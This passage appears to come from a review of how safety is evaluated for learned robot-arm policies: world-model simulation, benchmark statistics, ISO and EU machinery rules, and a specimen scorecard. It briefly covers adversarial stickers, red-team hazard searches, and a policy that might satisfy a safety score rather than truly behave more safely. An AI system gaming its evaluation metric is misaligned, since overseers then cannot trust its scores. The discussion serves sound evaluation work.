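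The model receives the current camera images and the robot's planned positions, and generates the images that the robot's four cameras would show next. The policy responds to these images with new movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

The first test compared predicted success rates with those on real robots under ordinary conditions, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot and the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The predicted rates were lower than the real ones but ranked the policies well.

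To simulate unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image-editing model to change a photograph from the overhead camera and a second version of Veo to fill in the other three views. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The team then built matching real scenes. For the policy that did best in ordinary conditions, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least and the unfamiliar object most. In some videos, the robot reached for a familiar banana when told to pick up a pink brush.

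Choromanski and colleagues measure errors in ranking with the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. For each of the $n$ policies or conditions compared, it finds the worst mistake in the predicted order and takes the difference between the two real success rates $R$:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot [\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\,]$$

The bracket is 1 if the prediction reverses the real order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies actually succeed in 80%, 70% and 40% of rollouts, and the predictions are 50%, 55% and 20%. Only the first two are in the wrong order, so the MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. This is low even though every prediction is at least 15 points too low.

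In the comparison of unfamiliar conditions, the MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. With only four kinds of change, a correlation that high could arise by chance. The study as a whole provides stronger evidence because it included more than 1,600 real trials. The ranking of policies was also good with changed backgrounds and added toys, but less clear with unfamiliar objects because all the policies did badly.

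The video model therefore seems useful for choosing between policies, but not for estimating how often a policy will fail. The same was true of the simpler forecasts Majumdar and colleagues made from edited photographs.

Predictions that are too low are cautious about task success, but they could understate the harm that the real robot would do. For example, a robot that fails to pick up a knife in the generated video can't cut anyone with it, but the real robot might pick it up and injure someone.

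For the red-team test, a language model kept only the proposed scenes where the danger depended on the image and instruction together. The robot in the video touched a person's hand next to a red block when told to grab the block quickly. It also closed a laptop with scissors lying inside when told to close it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

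This shows that the method can find real dangers before anyone is exposed to them. However, the paper doesn't report how many scenes were tried or how many predicted dangers failed to appear on the real robot, so readers can't tell how often the method's warnings are right.

The model still simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one generated video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. The model is probably more reliable about the arm's path than about the effects of contact, so it can show the lid closing on the scissors but isn't good evidence about whether the screen would crack. Eight-second rollouts are also too short for most household chores and for any harm that takes longer to develop.

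The team plans to replace the human judges with a vision-language model, which would add another source of error. Wan and colleagues cite GE-Sim 2.0, another video simulator, whose automatic judge was eight percentage points less accurate on generated rollouts than on recorded ones. Its developers attribute the gap to flaws in the generated video. A judge's accuracy on real recordings is therefore not enough reason to trust its scores on generated video.

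A partial remedy is to repeat some of the simulated trials on a real robot. SureSim, also in the survey, shifts the simulated estimate by the average difference between the paired results. If the real success rate is 10 points higher in the pairs, it adds 10 points to the estimate from all the simulated trials. This works less well for rare injuries, because a few dozen real trials will probably contain none, so they can't show whether the simulator produces too many or too few.

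### What a stranger needs to check a safety claim

Much of this uncertainty would be easier to judge if papers published more than percentages. Wan and colleagues list nine measures for reporting how reliable a check is, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues give advice on running the trials. Combining their advice with the problems above, a safety report should include:

- **Counts for every condition.** These should separate safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures, so that readers can calculate their own intervals. The number of different tasks and scenes matters as well as the number of rollouts.
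- **Starting conditions.** Simulated tests need the starting states and random seeds. Real ones need photographs or markings that let someone else put the objects in the same places.
- **Criteria written before the test.** These include every limit and when it applies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who writes them isn't the one who judges the rollouts, since a second person is more likely to notice ambiguities.
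- **The check's own errors.** False alarms and misses need separate counts, from the same kind of rollout as the main test. If people supply the correct answers, at least two should label some of the same rollouts.
- **Control runs.** An attack needs unattacked rollouts scored by the same check, and a policy trained to satisfy a check needs scoring by another one.
- **The order of the trials.** When comparing policies on a real robot, evaluators should alternate between them without knowing which is running. Otherwise, a change in the light or an evaluator's expectations could favour one policy.
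- **Recordings.** Stored positions and forces let other researchers apply different limits without running the robot again, and videos let them dispute a verdict.

The SO-101 pilot meets several of these requirements. Its report gives the counts for each task and the criteria for each violation, which is enough to calculate the interval of 6% to 34%. But a single person labelled each video once, so nobody can estimate how many of the four unsafe successes another observer would have counted.

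## What a safety suite adds to a capability suite

Recording forces, publishing limits and checking the checks all take work, and a laboratory that only wants to know which policy is best may wonder whether a success rate would do. The argument for a safety suite has three premises:

1. A decision to put a robot to work depends on the harm it does as well as the tasks it completes.
2. Task-completion scores don't show how much harm a robot does.
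3. Safety scores measure harm well enough to change some of these decisions.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but the second is an empirical claim that could be false. If more successful policies were always safer, ranking policies by success would also rank them by safety, and a separate safety suite would add little when choosing between them.

### Whether success predicts safety

Fan and colleagues tested this with 76 pairings of a policy and a suite in SafeVLA-Bench. They compared every pairing with every other, using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, it is

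$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of comparisons in which the pairing with the higher success rate also has the higher safety rate, and $D$ is the number in which it has the lower safety rate. Over all comparisons, tau was 0.53, so the success and safety rates ranked the two pairings in the same order about three times out of four.

However, 78% of those comparisons were between different suites. RoboCasa365's kitchen tasks are harder than LIBERO's and also lead to more violations, so success and safety tend to agree in a comparison across the two, whichever policies it involves. Comparisons within a suite are more relevant to somebody choosing a policy, who usually has one job in mind. Tau was only 0.34 within suites, which means the more successful of two policies was also the safer one about two times out of three, compared with half the time by chance. In three of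 the five suites, chance could explain the link.

On RoboCasa365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of nine policies, at 81.9%, but only the sixth-highest safety rate, at 50.1%. The top six safety rates were close, however, ranging from 50.1% to 53.1%. With 900 rollouts per policy, differences that small could be due to chance, and the nine policies also ran in two groups with different random seeds.

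The five policies that shared seeds, including Xiaomi-Robotics-1, provide better evidence. Their success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but their safety rates ranged only from 48.9% to 52.0%, so a policy's success rate was almost no help in predicting its safety rate.

### How far better policies are also safer

Better policies still tended to be safer, as tau was positive in every suite. Tau may understate the true link, because many LIBERO policies score within a few points of one another and sampling error changes their order.

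Failed rollouts broke a safety limit more often than successful ones (58% against 22%), so a policy that fails less often should break fewer limits, other things being equal. But successes were so common that they still made up roughly two thirds of the unsafe rollouts. The 18,000 rollouts included 3,324 unsafe successes, and the published rates imply about 1,700 unsafe failures. A capability-only suite would have counted the unsafe successes as plain successes.

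A policy that completes more tasks can be the safer choice even if its safety rate is no higher. Per 100 rollouts, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 completed about 23 tasks safely and had 48 unsafe rollouts, while Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed about 44 safely and had 50 unsafe rollouts. GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 therefore had 2.1 unsafe rollouts for each task completed safely and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had 1.1, which makes Xiaomi-Robotics-1 the better choice for getting a fixed amount of work done safely.

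A weaker version of the second premise holds. A policy's success rate gives some information about its safety, but not enough to choose between policies for a single job.

### When a safety score changes the choice

On LIBERO's spatial suite, where the arm puts a bowl on a plate, π0.5 succeeded in 99.0% of rollouts and InternVLA-M1 in 98.0%. Their safety rates were 75.5% and 91.0%, respectively. A suite that measured only capability would rank π0.5 slightly higher, because it succeeded in two more rollouts out of 200.

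Suppose that a completed task is worth $v$ to the owner and an unsafe rollout costs $h$. The average value of a rollout is then

$$v \times \text{success rate} \;-\; h \times (1 - \text{safety rate})$$

This gives $0.990v - 0.245h$ for π0.5 and $0.980v - 0.090h$ for InternVLA-M1. The second is larger when $h$ exceeds about $v/15$. An owner who would give up one completed task to avoid fifteen violations is therefore better off with InternVLA-M1.

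Whether a violation matters that much depends on what it was. Nearly all of π0.5's violations in this suite were objects that moved more than 5 millimetres. Sliding a plastic plate 6 millimetres does no harm, so the choice of policy should rest on the success rate for plastic plates, but on the safety rate for wine glasses near the edge of a shelf. The preference also doesn't hold for every task, because π0.5 was slightly the safer of the two on LIBERO's object suite.

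A safety suite can also show which tasks a policy performs unsafely. OpenVLA picked up a bowl next to a box of cookies in 19 of 20 rollouts but stayed within every safety limit in only 7. When the bowl was on the stove, all 20 rollouts succeeded safely. A developer could fix the first case with new demonstrations but would have no reason to look there from the success rates alone.

The third premise therefore holds for decisions like these, where the gap is large and the owner knows which violations matter. It does not hold, for example, when estimating how many people a robot will injure in a year, because no scene in SafeVLA-Bench contains a person and the absolute rates depend on where its designers set the limits.

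### Tasks that no policy completes cleanly

Some recorded violations may be caused by a flaw in the task or the rule. To find such cases, Fan and colleagues identified the policy with the smallest share of successes that were unsafe on each of their 58 tasks. If even that policy usually breaks a limit when it succeeds, the task is suspect.

In a RoboCasa365 task that involves moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a limit. For three other tasks, the lowest share of successful rollouts that broke a limit under any policy was 89.5% for a LIBERO task that involves operating a control, 76.7% for moving an object from the counter to a cabinet, and 57.1% for turning on a microwave. This lowest share was at least 20% in 15 of the 58 tasks.

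The violations have at least three possible explanations. The task may require forceful contact, the limit may be too strict for it, or all the policies may have learned the same rough movements from similar demonstrations. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures can't show whether the violations are unavoidable. A person could settle this by steering the simulated arm through the task. If they can empty the drawer within the limits, the policies are at fault.

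Until somebody does this, such tasks distort some comparisons. When every success on a task counts as unsafe, a policy raises its success-but-unsafe rate by getting better at that task. RoboCasa365 has 18 kinds of task in equal numbers here, so the drawer task alone could raise that rate by as much as 5.6 percentage points, with the largest increases for the most successful policies. Publishing the results with and without the suspect tasks would show the size of the distortion.

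None of this is a reason to prefer a capability-only suite, which would record the same rollouts as ordinary successes. The finding is useful even if the policies are not at fault. A café owner who learns that every available policy hits the microwave too hard could fit a switch that needs less force or leave that job to the staff.

### The policy and the installed robot

A more basic objection is that safety depends on the robot's whole installation. An arm that swings too fast can't hurt anyone if it works behind a fence and stops when the gate opens.

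Part 1 of the industrial standard ISO 10218 treats the robot as "an incomplete machine". Part 2 covers the application, which ISO (2025) defines to include the objects being handled, the task program and the supporting machinery. The introduction to Part 2 contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. A policy might move both in the same way and get the same benchmark score, but only the bolt could burn somebody.

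The second part starts with a risk assessment of the particular installation. It then covers guards, speed monitoring, protective and emergency stops, safe restarting and cybersecurity, and ends with validation and instructions for users. For work near people, one method slows or stops the robot as somebody approaches, and another limits its power and force. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be validated as collaborative.

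Many of these protections work whatever the policy commands. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, describe filters that check a learned policy's action before the robot carries it out and change it as little as possible. In simplified form, the filter chooses

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \lVert a - a_\pi \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f(a) \le F_{\max}$$

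where $a_\pi$ is the action the policy wanted, $\hat f(a)$ is the predicted contact force of an alternative action $a$, and $F_{\max}$ is the limit. If the policy's own action is gentle enough, the filter leaves it alone. The protection is only as good as the force prediction, which is difficult at the moment when a moving arm first touches something.

European Union law also requires an assessment of the complete machine. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must meet essential health and safety requirements, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment. They then declare that the machine conforms and attach the CE mark, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

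Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that six categories need an outside assessor. One of the six, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, and the certification company Intertek (2025) points out that this leaves it unclear whether a program that stops learning before sale counts.

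The wording suggests that a learned policy needn't fall into this category just because it moves a dangerous arm. If a conventional scanner detects people and stops the arm, the scanner performs the safety function. A learned program that detects people and triggers the stop is more likely to fall into the category.

The rules on AI in machinery are also incomplete. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP explains that a further legal act under the Machinery Regulation, due by 2 August 2028, will now set the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines.

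| | Safety benchmark for policies | ISO 10218-2 and EU machinery law |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The policy's movements in fixed scenes | The complete machine in its intended use |
| Where the hazards come from | Limits that the designers chose | A risk assessment |
| Protective equipment | Usually none | Guards, monitoring and stops |
| Result | Rates for comparing policies | Under EU law, a declaration of conformity and a CE mark |

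A policy's violation rate matters to whoever designs the whole robot system, even though the objection is right that no benchmark score can certify a robot. Kube and colleagues likewise conclude that readiness for factories depends less on isolated benchmark successes than on building safety and other practical requirements into the whole system.

One reason is that a protective stop interrupts the work. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 44.2% of its RoboCasa365 tasks without a violation. If every violation triggered a stop that ended the attempt, its success rate would fall by just under half. Real equipment wouldn't stop every time a cup tilted, so the loss would probably be smaller, but a success rate alone doesn't show it.

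Guards also mainly protect people. A fence around the arm does nothing for the plates inside it.

The ISO standard for industrial robots excludes household consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. It also doesn't cover the hazards of an arm's movement on a mobile base. The RoboCasa365 robot is an arm on a mobile base in a household kitchen, where a fence is rarely practical, so safety depends more on how the policy behaves.

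### When developers train on the score

A published score can become a training target, and a policy's score may then improve more than its behaviour. Fan and colleagues' experiment, in which they trained π0.5 on their own safety verdicts, is a useful test case.

The study ran the policy eight times from each of 200 starting states in LIBERO's spatial suite. The policy succeeded in 1,577 of the 1,600 rollouts, but 202 of these successes broke a safety limit. The study then paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting state. A success-only score would rate both rollouts in a pair the same.

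They then used a form of *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour the preferred example in each pair. Write $L(e)$ for the policy's error in reproducing the movements of rollout $e$, and $\Delta(e)$ for the difference between that error and the original policy's. For a safe rollout $e^+$ and an unsafe one $e^-$, training minimises

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\beta\,[\Delta(e^+) - \Delta(e^-)]\big)\Big) + \lambda\, L(e^+)$$

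The first term shrinks as the policy becomes better at the safe movements relative to the unsafe ones. The second term keeps the policy good at the safe movements in absolute terms. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the two terms.

Averaged over the three training runs, the safety rate rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The fall is fewer than two extra failures in 200 rollouts, so it could be chance. Further training on randomly chosen successes left the safety rate at 84.0%, which suggests that the preferences caused the gain, rather than the extra training alone. The size of the gain is uncertain because the three runs reached 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%.

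The improvement was also mostly limited to two tasks, in which the bowl started on a small dish or next to the cookie box. Before training, these tasks accounted for 24 of the 29 unsafe successes in the test. Training cut those 24 to about 12 on average, and the 5 in the other eight tasks to an average of 4.

The stored rollouts could help show whether the policy learned to keep clear of other objects or only to satisfy the 5-millimetre rule. Most objects should barely move if it learned to keep clear, while many should move just under 5 millimetres if it learned only the rule.

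The same problem affects success rates, which developers already train for. When Safety-CHORES trained a policy to find and pick up objects for success alone, the policy's safety cost tripled. Not publishing a safety score would leave developers with an incentive to train this way. It seems better to publish the score and keep some tasks and limits secret for the final test. A policy trained on the public limits would then have to do well on limits that weren't in its training.

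### A specimen scorecard

The scorecard below shows made-up results for an invented policy that clears cups and plates from canteen tables. The prices assume roughly 3 cents per simulated rollout, the figure in the Provael funding request. That figure is for a small policy, so a larger one would probably cost more.

| Test | Invented result | Decision it could change | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
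| Normal conditions | Completes 184 of 200 tasks (92%) | Whether the robot does enough work to be worth buying | 200 rollouts, about $6 |
| Perturbation test | Completes 1,300 of 2,000 (65%), but only 90 of the 200 with a shifted camera | Whether to fix the camera more firmly or record new training data | 2,000 rollouts, about $60 |
| Adversarial attack | Completes 40 of 200 with a computed sticker on the table and 160 of 200 with a randomly coloured one | Whether strangers can be near the table unsupervised | 400 rollouts, about $12, plus an expert's time |
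| Red teaming | In one scene found by search, grips a knife by the blade in 12 of 20 repeat runs | Whether staff must remove the knives first | 1,000 rollouts, about $30, plus a day or so to place hazards |
| Safety-limit check | On the first row's 200 rollouts: 138 safe successes, 46 unsafe successes, 6 safe failures, 10 unsafe failures | Which policy to buy, or which crockery to use with it | Seconds of computing if the simulator recorded forces and positions |

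With a capability-only suite, the canteen would see only the first row and would probably buy the robot. The last row shows that a quarter of the successes were unsafe. Suppose the arm nudged another object in 40 of those 46 rollouts and exceeded the force limit in the other six. A canteen with plastic cups could ignore most of the nudges and look into the six rollouts that exceeded the limit, while one with glassware might choose another policy.

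The canteen can act on the knife result straight away, but to decide whether to spend money on the camera, it would have to find out for itself how often people knock the camera. If the robot also took spoken requests, the scorecard would need another row for pairs of harmless and dangerous instructions.

These prices leave out the largest expenses, which are building a simulated canteen that resembles the real one and repeating at least some of the tests on a real arm. Fan and colleagues list nine signals that their limits require. Three come from equipment that most arms already have, and five need calibration or additional modelling. The ninth, the movement of other objects, needs external cameras or another tracking system. The arm's own force sensors can't detect one plate knocking into another.

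A test is worth running only if its result could change what the buyer does. A canteen that has already decided to keep strangers away from the table can skip the attack test. Skipping the safety-limit check is much harder to justify in simulation, because it uses rollouts already run for the test in the first row.
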